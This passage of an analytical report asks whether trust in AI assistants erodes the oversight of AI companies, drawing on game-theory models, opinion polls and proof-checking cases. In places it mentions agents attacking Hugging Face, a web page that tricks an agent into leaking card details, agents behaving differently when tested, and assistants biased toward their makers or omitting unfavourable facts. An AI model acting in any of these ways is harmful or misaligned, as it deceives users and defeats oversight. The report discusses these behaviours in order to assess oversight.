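The worry that newspapers will investigate AI companies less as readers leave therefore holds only if q falls below the threshold. A separate problem, unrelated to the number of readers, is that investigation is hardest to pay for when faults are rare, because a commentator who calls every product safe will then seldom be wrong. When such guesses are wrong only one time in ten, the 17 per cent in the example rises to 83 per cent.

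The condition probably overstates how many readers an investigative newspaper needs, because it counts only users. A report that prompts an attorney general to sue can establish a newspaper's reputation even if few users read it.

The results also depend on whom commentators investigate. When commentators in the press investigate developers, they can replace regulators. Users follow the commentators' advice, developers comply to keep their customers, and regulators save money by making no effort. This outcome is stable if commentators profit from investigating when every user follows them, and if developers earn more from sales than they spend on safety. But if the press later declines, there is no working regulator.

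When commentators investigate regulators instead, diligent regulation can be part of a stable outcome. Investigating must again be worthwhile for the commentators, b_R must exceed c_R, and the penalty for unsafe developers must exceed the cost of compliance. This kind of reporting gives regulators the public reputations that users need to trust conditionally, so a newspaper that exposes an idle regulator may strengthen oversight more than one that reviews products.

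*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves regulators out of its model. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, pay to follow a good news outlet, or follow a bad one that is free and right half the time. The simulations often run in a cycle. When many users follow the good outlet, developers make safe products. Users then stop paying for information and adopt everything, which lets developers profit from unsafe products until the good outlet is worth paying for again.

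In one of the paper's examples, users do better to adopt a product blindly than to follow the good outlet once more than about 88 per cent of developers are safe. The example assumes that the outlet is right 90 per cent of the time and that following it lowers a user's payoff by 0.05. Adopting a safe product raises the payoff by 0.4, and adopting an unsafe one lowers it by 0.8.

The researchers tried about 1.17 million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 per cent ended with every developer acting unsafely and every user refusing AI. Smaller simulated populations, in which players occasionally tried a new strategy at random, could escape from that state.

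### When most users never check

In a fourth model, by Bashir and colleagues, trust means monitoring less. A user deals with the same developer over many rounds, and each check slightly reduces the user's payoff. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every round and stop adopting once they find the product is unsafe. Others relax after a run of safe rounds, or give up after a run of unsafe ones, and then check only occasionally.

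Consider just the users who always adopt, a share a of the total, and those who check every round. Let b_c be a developer's income from each round of adoption, c the extra cost of making the product safe, v the penalty for an unsafe product (not the regulator's cost, as in the model by Alalawi and colleagues), and r the number of rounds. A safe developer earns b_c − c per round from both groups. An unsafe developer earns b_c − v per round from users who never check, but keeps those who do for only one round out of r. Unsafe development pays when

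a(b_c − v) + (1 − a)(b_c − v)/r > b_c − c

If b_c = 4, c = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 10, the left side is 0.35 + 3.15a and the right side is 3. Unsafe development then pays once about 84 per cent of users never check. These are illustrative values, since the paper's own runs set c at 0.5. About one careful user in six is enough to keep developers safe in this example, but it takes many more if safety is expensive:

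| Cost of safety (c) | Unsafe development pays if more than this share of users never check |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 97% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 21% |

If the penalty is at least as large as the cost of safety, unsafe development never pays, however few users check. Bashir and colleagues reach a similar result when they let all five kinds of user compete. They find three simple long-run outcomes:

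| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers make unsafe AI and nobody adopts it | Unsafe AI harms its users |
| Developers make unsafe AI and everybody adopts it | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Developers make safe AI and everybody adopts it | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

When unsafe AI harms its users and penalties are high, a society could settle into either safe adoption or no adoption, depending on how it starts.

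Nobody checks in the safe outcome, because the penalty alone makes unsafe development unprofitable. This counts against the fourth premise, because strong enough laws could protect users who have stopped paying attention. But the model charges developers the penalty in every round in which somebody adopts an unsafe product, as if the authorities always found out. In practice, v is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. A penalty of 5 with a 30 per cent chance of detection makes v 1.5, which is more than the cost of safety in the example. If users who no longer check also stop complaining, and the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, v is only 0.5, so their carelessness weakens the law as well as their own defences.

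When penalties are lower than the cost of safety, the result depends largely on how much it costs users to check. In simulations with v = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a low checking cost led all developers to make safe products. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product was worth to a user, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and adoption collapsed.

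The researchers also ran a version in which simulated players learned by trial and error instead of copying others. Safe development then persisted at higher checking costs because some users kept checking. When players experimented ten times as often, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2, where safety had otherwise died out. A population therefore seems to be safer if some of its members keep trying options that don't appear to benefit them.

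Checking can work without being constant. In the paper's simulations, a user who relaxed after three safe rounds then checked only a quarter of the time, and so made fewer than five checks on average over ten rounds with a safe developer. The model does not allow a developer to behave well for three rounds and then turn unsafe, but the result can be worked out from the payoffs. With the values used for the 84 per cent figure, and users who all relax in this way, such a developer would sell about 3.5 unsafe rounds on average and earn about 2.1 per round overall, compared with 3 for staying safe. Turning unsafe would start to earn more than staying safe only if relaxed users checked as rarely as about one round in twenty.

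### Regulators on fixed budgets

Conditional users can influence regulators in these models only because b_R, the benefit regulators receive, depends on adoption. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* that the money for this could come from taxes on AI sales, or from governments that spend more on regulation as AI use grows. Adoption is only loosely tied to the funding of a body like the FTC, because Congress sets its budget.

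If a regulator receives the same budget however many people adopt AI, the term s·b_R disappears from the formula, leaving −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v). Careful users can then affect the regulator only by persuading politicians to reward good work. This weakens the case for conditional trust as a remedy. It also weakens the argument that assistants threaten regulators, because a regulator that never depended on careful users loses nothing when they become careless. The model suits private certifiers better, because a certifier whose customers insist on a reliable safety mark loses business if it is careless.

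### Harm to people who did not choose the product

The models by Han's group count only harm to the person using the product, a limit that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. But AI can also harm others, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If an AI system serves its user well and harms somebody else, the user has no selfish reason to refuse it. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, this corresponds to unsafe AI that still benefits its users. If the penalty is then smaller than the cost of safety, the stable outcome is unsafe AI that everybody adopts. Users could check every round and find no harm to themselves, so penalties matter more for such harms than users' vigilance does.

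*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) includes harm to bystanders. Villagers choose between a genie that seeks their approval and one that weighs the harm each wish would do to the village. Talking about past harms can lead the village to choose the second genie, but this does not guarantee that villagers will be better off. That genie audits itself, and if it measures harm in a way that conflicts with the villagers' values, they can end up worse off and unable to switch back.

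### An assistant in the newspaper's place

None of the models by Han's group includes an assistant that people consult instead of the press. One can easily be added to the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, as a free source that is right 85 per cent of the time. With the values given earlier, users are then never better off following a newspaper that is right 90 per cent of the time but costs 0.05 to follow, whatever share of developers are safe.

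Trusting an AI assistant without checking need not weaken oversight, because developers still lose customers when the assistant identifies an unsafe product. If safety costs a developer half of what it earns from a sale, as in the paper's example, and every user follows the assistant, safe development pays as long as the advice is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

The danger is that the assistant may depend on the newspaper for its information. Each user does better by asking the assistant, so the newspaper loses subscribers and investigates less. The assistant's advice then gets worse, and once it is right less than 75 per cent of the time, developers do better by developing unsafely. The assistant could also be biased, for example towards its own maker's products, whereas the bad outlet in the model recommends safe and unsafe developers equally often.

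### Thresholds without data

The researchers did not fit any of these models to data. Balabanova and colleagues argue that there is no clear data yet on how different kinds of regulation work, and that AI is changing too fast to wait for it. The thresholds of 31 and 84 per cent therefore show how a tipping point can arise, but not where the real one is. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size because the direction does not depend on the exact values.

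Buscemi and colleagues ran something closer to an experiment, but with language models instead of people. GPT-4o and Mistral Large played the user, developer and regulator in the game that Alalawi and colleagues designed. In single-round games, conditional trust made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant. The Mistral games mostly ended with users refusing AI and developers and regulators making no effort. Both models are now old, and their disagreement is better evidence of how they were trained than of how people would behave.

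The model also simplifies by counting every user equally, which affects the results. A developer cares about income, so the condition for unsafe development should define a as the share of income from customers who never check. If businesses with their own security staff provide 60 per cent of a company's income and all of them check, a is at most 40 per cent, even if no private customer checks. With a safety cost of 1, unsafe products would then be unprofitable. They could still be profitable for a company that sells mainly to the public, or if their faults harm only private customers.

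Researchers could estimate some of these quantities. To estimate s, they could find an AI product whose regulator has stopped testing it, tell a random half of its users that the testing has stopped, and count how many more of them quit using the product than in the other half.

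## Whether distrust of AI companies keeps oversight strong

The fifth premise is that nothing else makes up for the loss of oversight. One objection is that people can trust an assistant while distrusting the company that makes it. Even if they stop reading about AI companies, they might still vote for candidates who would oversee those companies.

### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

In the 2025 surveys behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. So at least about 21 per cent trusted chatbots without trusting the companies.

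Americans also seem to think better of the products than of the people who run the companies. In a May survey of 1,048 US adults reported in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), 31 per cent agreed that AI companies were making information easier to access, but only 12 per cent agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. A third thought the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns about AI.

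Much of this distrust is vague. In March and April, 73 per cent of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 44 per cent had none on OpenAI. People who distrust AI companies in general may not know what each one has done.

### How worried people are

Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

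Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in Laughlin's survey, only 20 per cent agreed there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation. People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think unlikely, so the two results are compatible, but the second suggests that far fewer than 73 per cent expect a catastrophe.

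Worry about AI doesn't always lead people to demand scrutiny of AI companies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he was mainly concerned about AI taking jobs, including his own. A law against driverless trucks might satisfy him, but it would not reveal how OpenAI tests its agents.

### Wanting a check and doubting the checkers

People may want oversight of AI companies but doubt everyone who could provide it. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least 26 per cent must therefore have doubted both.

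| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In government to regulate AI: all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In companies to develop and use AI responsibly: all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

(The party figures include independents who lean towards a party.)

Laughlin found a similar order when he asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who trusted a group minus the share who distrusted it, was −14 for AI companies, −22 for news organisations and −28 for the federal government. The question was about using AI rather than overseeing it, so some people may have been thinking of news articles written by chatbots. Still, the press and the government do much of the checking of AI companies, and Americans trusted both even less than they trusted the companies.

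Trust in government to regulate AI is unusually low in the United States. Kogan Page's *How Technology Governance Can Solve AI's Digital Trust Problem* cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that 54 per cent of people worldwide trusted their own government to regulate AI. Only 31 per cent of Americans did, the lowest share of any country.

People can have low confidence in the government for opposite reasons. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the administration was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She doubts the government because she thinks it regulates too little. Someone who doubts it because he expects officials to write clumsy rules might report the same low confidence to a pollster.

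Even people who expect little from officials can have good reason to support regulation. In simple terms, a rule is worth having if

p × H > c

where H is the harm the rule could prevent, p is the chance that officials make it work, and c is its cost. If someone puts the harm at 100 and the cost at 10, she should support the rule as long as officials have more than a 10 per cent chance of making it work. If she puts the harm at only 20, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. Fear of AI can therefore outweigh distrust of the government, though not if she thinks officials have no chance at all.

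### Who supports regulation

Survey evidence fits this reasoning fairly well. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulation in all of them. Support was stronger among people who thought AI was riskier and among those who knew more about AI. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies made a clear difference.

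The researchers also had people choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, a difference about four times as large as for either of the other features. They apparently cared more about the purpose of the rules than about who would enforce them. But people can agree in a survey that AI "requires regulation" without giving anything up, and the question did not mention a regulator they might dislike.

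Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, asked about more drastic measures. They used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more of each kind of trust, holding the other kinds and people's backgrounds constant:

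| | Slowing development | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 |

These results weaken the objection. Someone whose trust in AI systems is one standard deviation above average and whose trust in AI companies is one below is predicted to support slowing AI slightly less than the average person does. Her distrust of the companies raises her predicted support by 0.27, but her trust in the systems lowers it by 0.37. Her predicted support for bans is 0.28 below average. Distrust of the companies seems to offset most of the effect of trusting the systems on support for slowing AI, but much less of the effect on support for bans.

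The figures cannot show that trust in AI reduces support for restrictions, because wanting AI stopped may itself lead people to say they distrust chatbots. When Bullock and colleagues also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the links with trust weakened, and perceived danger became by far the strongest predictor of support for restrictions.

The positive result for trust in government also needs careful interpretation, because two of the three questions behind that measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With only the question that mentioned trust, the figure for slowing development fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Without any adjustment, people who said they trusted governments were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they also tended to trust AI and its makers. Believing that governments can regulate AI may therefore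 matter more than trusting them generally.

People who encountered AI more often, either directly or in the news, were somewhat less supportive of slowing it down. This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust. (One version of their full model has a positive figure for exposure, but this looks like a copying error because it exactly matches the figure for trust in government.) Using assistants does not by itself seem to make people complacent. Younger adults use chatbots much more than older adults, yet in Pew's survey 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

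Comparing countries gives another hint that trust in assistants goes with weaker demand for regulation. Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT, meaning the share who trust it minus the share who don't, for six of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied:

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Support for regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 | Among the highest |
| United States | 18 | Among the highest |
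| Germany | 22 | Somewhat lower |
| South Africa | 50 | Among the lowest |
| Brazil | 56 | Somewhat lower |
| India | 73 | Among the lowest |

A comparison of six countries that differ in wealth, politics and much else can't establish a cause, and even Indians and South Africans mostly favoured regulation. But Laughlin also found that trust in ChatGPT was rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world, so distrust may be a weaker safeguard there than American polls suggest.

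### When worry becomes law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on large AI developers, and public worry may have helped. But worry is widespread in other states too, so it is not enough by itself. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the major powers' approaches and judged that US policy, which emphasizes innovation and relies on the market, matched public preferences least well, including those of Americans. They judged the European Union's approach the closest match, yet the EU has postponed the requirements it set for high-risk systems.

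President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. According to Ortutay and Sanders, slightly fewer than half of Americans think competing with China is a highly important goal for AI policy, far fewer than the number who want AI kept under human control. Sixty-seven per cent disapprove of how Trump is handling AI.

Voters who want stricter oversight don't have an obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted Democrats to handle AI better and 21 per cent trusted Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. A party could try to win over those who trusted neither by promising to control AI, but it would have to persuade them that it meant it. Until one does, worried voters will probably choose candidates on other issues.

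Politicians may also share less of the public's concern, because legislators tend to come from the group with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in this group favored safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, though they had a stronger preference for government over company authority.

A serious accident could change this. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where striking events have strongly affected what people want from regulators. The July attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have strongly affected opinion about how fast AI is advancing. In February, Pew found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in September AP-NORC found 64 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Pew offered the answer "not sure" and 16 per cent chose it.

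### The case for distrust

Low trust in regulators and newspapers, which this report has so far counted as a loss, is sometimes deserved. An agency that misses obvious faults ought to lose trust, and a newspaper that keeps making mistakes ought to lose readers. Oversight also depends on some distrust of whoever is being overseen. Shareholders pay for auditors because they don't want to take the managers' word for the accounts, and a public that fully trusted OpenAI would see little point in paying anybody to investigate it.

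The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the best-known version of this argument. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls "misconceived" the common ideas that trust has declined, that there should be more of it and that society should rebuild it. She explains why most clearly in a 2009 lecture about auditing. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it, as investors in Bernard Madoff's fraud discovered. The aim should therefore be to trust the trustworthy and no one else, rather than to increase trust overall.

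O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, also doubts that polls about trust are much use, because they record attitudes to whole classes of people, while in practice people have to judge particular cases. In a 2007 British poll, 18 per cent of people said they generally trusted journalists to tell the truth, but many of the others presumably believed some journalists about some things. Similarly, an American who has no confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate AI" might still believe a particular finding by the Federal Trade Commission. Pew's 67 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of a crisis than it looks.

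Knowing who is trustworthy is much harder than knowing who is trusted, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Audits and other forms of accountability can punish bad conduct and give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. O'Neill thinks many are bad at punishing misconduct and even worse at providing that evidence. She points to medical consent forms that protect doctors from liability but that patients can't understand, and to school league tables that are easy to read only because they treat all exam subjects as equally hard. She says trust declined in Britain and elsewhere during two or three decades of stricter accountability.

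An AI company could satisfy every reporting rule without the public learning anything useful. Few people could use a long safety framework to decide whether to connect a bank card to an AI agent. By O'Neill's standard, a regulator that publishes only such documents may make companies safer without giving ordinary people a good reason to trust those companies.

Martino Maggetti and Madalina Busuioc, who study public governance, make a similar case about AI. In *Worthy of Trust?* (2025), they object to research that looks for ways to raise people's trust in AI without asking how well the systems work. They call the result "manufactured trust" and argue that some "healthy skepticism" helps keep AI fair and accountable. Flanders and Nungsari summarise the pair's 2026 article of the same title as favouring calibrated trust, which rests on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness and takes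 account of people's vulnerability.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants the public to trust regulators more regardless of what regulators do, but a weaker one to the argument about assistants, which is about whether people still pay attention to what overseers find. Busuioc and Maggetti themselves warn that unconditional distrust of AI in the public sector can undermine good government.

### Distrust that no finding can change

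Distrust helps oversight when it makes people ask for evidence, and harms it when it makes them ignore the evidence they get. Suppose the woman with the new AI agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it mishandles bank details, and a regulator then announces that it does. How far she should change her mind depends on how likely she thinks the regulator was to say so in either case:

| Her view of the regulator | Chance it announces a fault if there is one | Chance it announces one if there isn't | Her belief in the fault afterwards |
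|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Often acts for political reasons | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Would accuse the company anyway | 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the second row she is sceptical, but the announcement still makes her more cautious. In the last row the regulator's investigation makes no difference. O'Neill's example of misplaced mistrust is the MMR vaccine, which some parents in Britain and Germany refused because they wrongly believed it was riskier than measles. Another safety study does little to persuade parents who assume that health officials would call the vaccine safe whether or not it was.

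Pew's figures by party suggest that some American distrust is closer to the last row than to the kind O'Neill favors. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Democrats' doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by nine. Some of this shift may be justified, because the new administration did change AI policy. But if people judge a finding mainly by the party of the official who announces it, many Republicans will discount California's lawsuit, which a Democratic attorney general brought, and many Democrats will discount the Federal Trade Commission's investigation.

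People who distrust every AI company equally also give none of them a reason to become safer, like the users in the game-theory models who adopt everything. Many people who distrust AI still use it. In Laughlin's data, 63 per cent of Americans trusted AI only a little or not at all in May, and 49 per cent reported using chatbots in April. If both figures are right, at least 12 per cent of Americans use chatbots despite having little or no trust in AI. Their distrust does not hurt AI companies unless they also vote for stricter laws or complain.

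People who dismiss regulators, newspapers and companies still have to decide whether to connect their bank cards to an AI assistant. For those who trust chatbots, the assistant may be the only source they are willing to ask. Its answer will depend on reporting and investigations they would have dismissed if they had read them directly, and on training by a company they say they don't trust.

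## Whether AI systems can do the checking instead

The fifth premise would also fail if AI made overseers stronger or did their work for them. AI already lets a small staff examine more material. Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts for security incidents, and a person reading one a minute without a break would need more than 900 years to read them all. An outside investigator with access to those records would have to use software too.

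Cheaper investigations could also make up for lost readers. In the model of news commentators by Balabanova and colleagues, one set of values makes investigating worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the press. If AI halved the cost of an investigation, that threshold would fall to a quarter. AI would probably save more on work that consists of reading documents than on work that depends on persuading a nervous employee to talk.

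If an AI system does the checking, somebody still has to decide whether to believe what it found. In cryptography and mathematics, people have recently accepted important results from AI systems without having to trust the systems.

### Where the seeds came from

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted ECDSA, a method that computers use to sign messages, along with a list of recommended elliptic curves. A number called a seed helped define each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen seeds that produced curves it could break. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best story available until then, that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had generated the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

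In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under half an hour (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tried each batch as a seed until one gave a valid curve. For the curve P-256, the clock time was 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

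The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how he verified the claim by writing his own version of the procedure in another programming language, which anyone else can also do.

A match by coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying the first 8,000 candidates for every second would mean examining about 500 billion numbers. A 20-byte seed can take about 10⁴⁸ values. The chance of hitting one published seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶, and the procedure produces several of them. The result would be just as well supported if Claude had guessed the method or given a false account of how it found it.

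The further question of whether the NSA planted a weakness needed an argument as well as a program. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how someone with about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from could have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that the clock method leaves only about 2³⁰ choices, roughly a trillionth of what the technique needs, even if the agency could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates for each second. The method yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found a good reason why half are missing. Valsorda allowed for this by counting 16 candidates per second instead of one.

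### Proofs that a computer checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People generally leave the checking to a computer because there are so many steps. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, every proof must pass a check by a small program called the kernel, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the author.

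This matters more now that AI writes the proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work and ran to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody will read, or needs to read, all 13 million lines.

People do have to read the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are whole numbers above zero and n is a whole number of three or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version in code that looks right but allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too weak could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept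 a valid proof of the easy one.

OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October. Xena reports that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of the papers answers a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The author also ran out of memory when trying to run Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem, and Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside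 examiner with fewer contacts might have had to trust the company's claims about the proof.

### When two checkers make mistakes at once

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It was wrong, but the proof checker Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately.

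In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, published a week later, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the error to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and an out-of-date version of nanoda wrongly accepted that part. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

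The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as a lesson against relying on second checkers, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error of this kind that the main checker had missed. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI model specialised in security, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to publish a false proof, so Paulson's statement may still have been true, but a second checker would have stopped anyone who tried.

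*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional proof checkers that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is sound. Breitner, who supervised the work, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November when they rushed to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

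Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, although con-leche is meant to guard against faults in that kernel. This circularity does little harm, because a false proof would get through only if the kernel had wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche and con-leche then wrongly accepted the false proof. Anyone can also run the proof about con-leche through the other checkers. De Moura says that bugs could remain in the software used to build con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language as a further safeguard.

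### Why few claims about safety can be settled this way

The assistant told the woman that her new agent was safe if she set a spending limit. People already use Lean to prove things about ordinary software, so the company might prove that its payment program never spends more than the limit. Even a valid proof would leave her with most of the risk. "The train ticket she meant" has no formal definition, so nobody can prove in the same way that the agent will buy it.

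Claims that an AI system has a fault are often more like the claim about the seeds. If an AI checker finds a web page that tricks the agent into revealing card details, a reporter can visit the page with her own agent and watch it happen, so she doesn't have to trust the checker. This works less well if the agent behaves differently each time, and not at all if the system is internal, like the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face.

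It is much harder to show that no such page exists. If n independent tests produce no failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about

3 / n

After 3,000 clean tests, the agent could still fail once in 1,000 purchases. At that rate, if its users made a million purchases a day, 1,000 would go wrong. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real purchases and that the agent acts the same way when somebody is testing it. An AI checker could run many more tests than people can, but its results would still depend on these assumptions.

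AI is therefore likely to help overseers more with finding faults than with certifying that a product has none. That helps reporters and prosecutors, since much of their work is finding faults. It helps the woman less, because she asked whether the agent was safe.

### The problem of circularity

An assistant that reports on AI may have the same weaknesses as the system it reports on. If two models learned from similar data, a trick that fools one may fool the other, just as lean4lean shared a fault with the kernel it copied. Adding more checkers of the same kind then achieves little. Suppose that each checker misses one fault in ten. The last column assumes that half of each checker's misses come from a weakness that all of them share:

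| Number of checkers | Faults that all of them miss, if their errors are unrelated | Faults that all of them miss, if half their errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Another danger is that the AI systems doing the checking may share sources. Marchal and colleagues describe an agent that, while reporting on market sentiment, picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems repeat the story, and it soon seems to have many independent sources. The same could happen with a reassuring claim in an AI company's press release. Three assistants might all call the woman's agent safe because they had all read articles based on that release.

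The company that owns an assistant could also use it to protect the company's reputation without making it lie. It could train the assistant to mention a lawsuit against the company only when a user asked about it by name, and users who had never heard of the lawsuit would not notice the omission. The company could also change this behaviour overnight.

### Models that prefer their own work

Models may favour AI output even when nobody has told them to. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the six met the standard the group expects of its employees. They also struggled to pick out the key findings, which is a serious weakness in any system that summarises an investigation.

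A model may have this preference because it rates text more highly when it resembles what it would have written, not because of any loyalty to a company. But the effect on oversight could be similar if a company had a model grade its own answers, or choose between its own account of an incident and a human investigator's. The result concerns research tasks, so it does not show how an assistant would describe its maker's safety record.

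A direct test would put the same questions about two companies, A and B, to both companies' assistants. Independent graders, who did not know which assistant had written which answer, would score how favourable each answer was to the company it described. The average favour that the assistants show to their own makers is

½ [(A's assistant on A − A's assistant on B) − (B's assistant on A − B's assistant on B)]

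If company A's assistant gives A 8 out of 10 and company B 6, while B's assistant gives both companies 7, each assistant favours its own maker by one point compared with the other assistant's scores. If both assistants give A 8 and B 6, the result is zero, since A may really be the more careful company.

The formula would miss a bias that both assistants share, such as playing down incidents at every AI company. To detect a shared bias, graders would have to compare the answers with a list of documented facts. They might ask each assistant how often OpenAI has lost control of agents during testing, and check whether it mentions California's allegation that the company disclosed only some of the incidents. Researchers would have to repeat the test after every major update.

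### What makes a check independent

For an AI system to replace an outside examiner, it should make different errors from the system it examines, and somebody other than that system's maker should control it. People should also be able to reproduce what it finds. Some possible arrangements do better than others:

| Arrangement | Different errors | Different control | Results that people can reproduce |
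|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model searches the company's own records | Unlikely if the two models are closely related | No | Only if outsiders can see the records |
| A rival company's assistant answers questions about a product | Partly | Yes, but the rival gains from criticism | Yes, if it cites sources that people can open |
| A regulator runs a downloadable model on records it has demanded | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the cases it flags |

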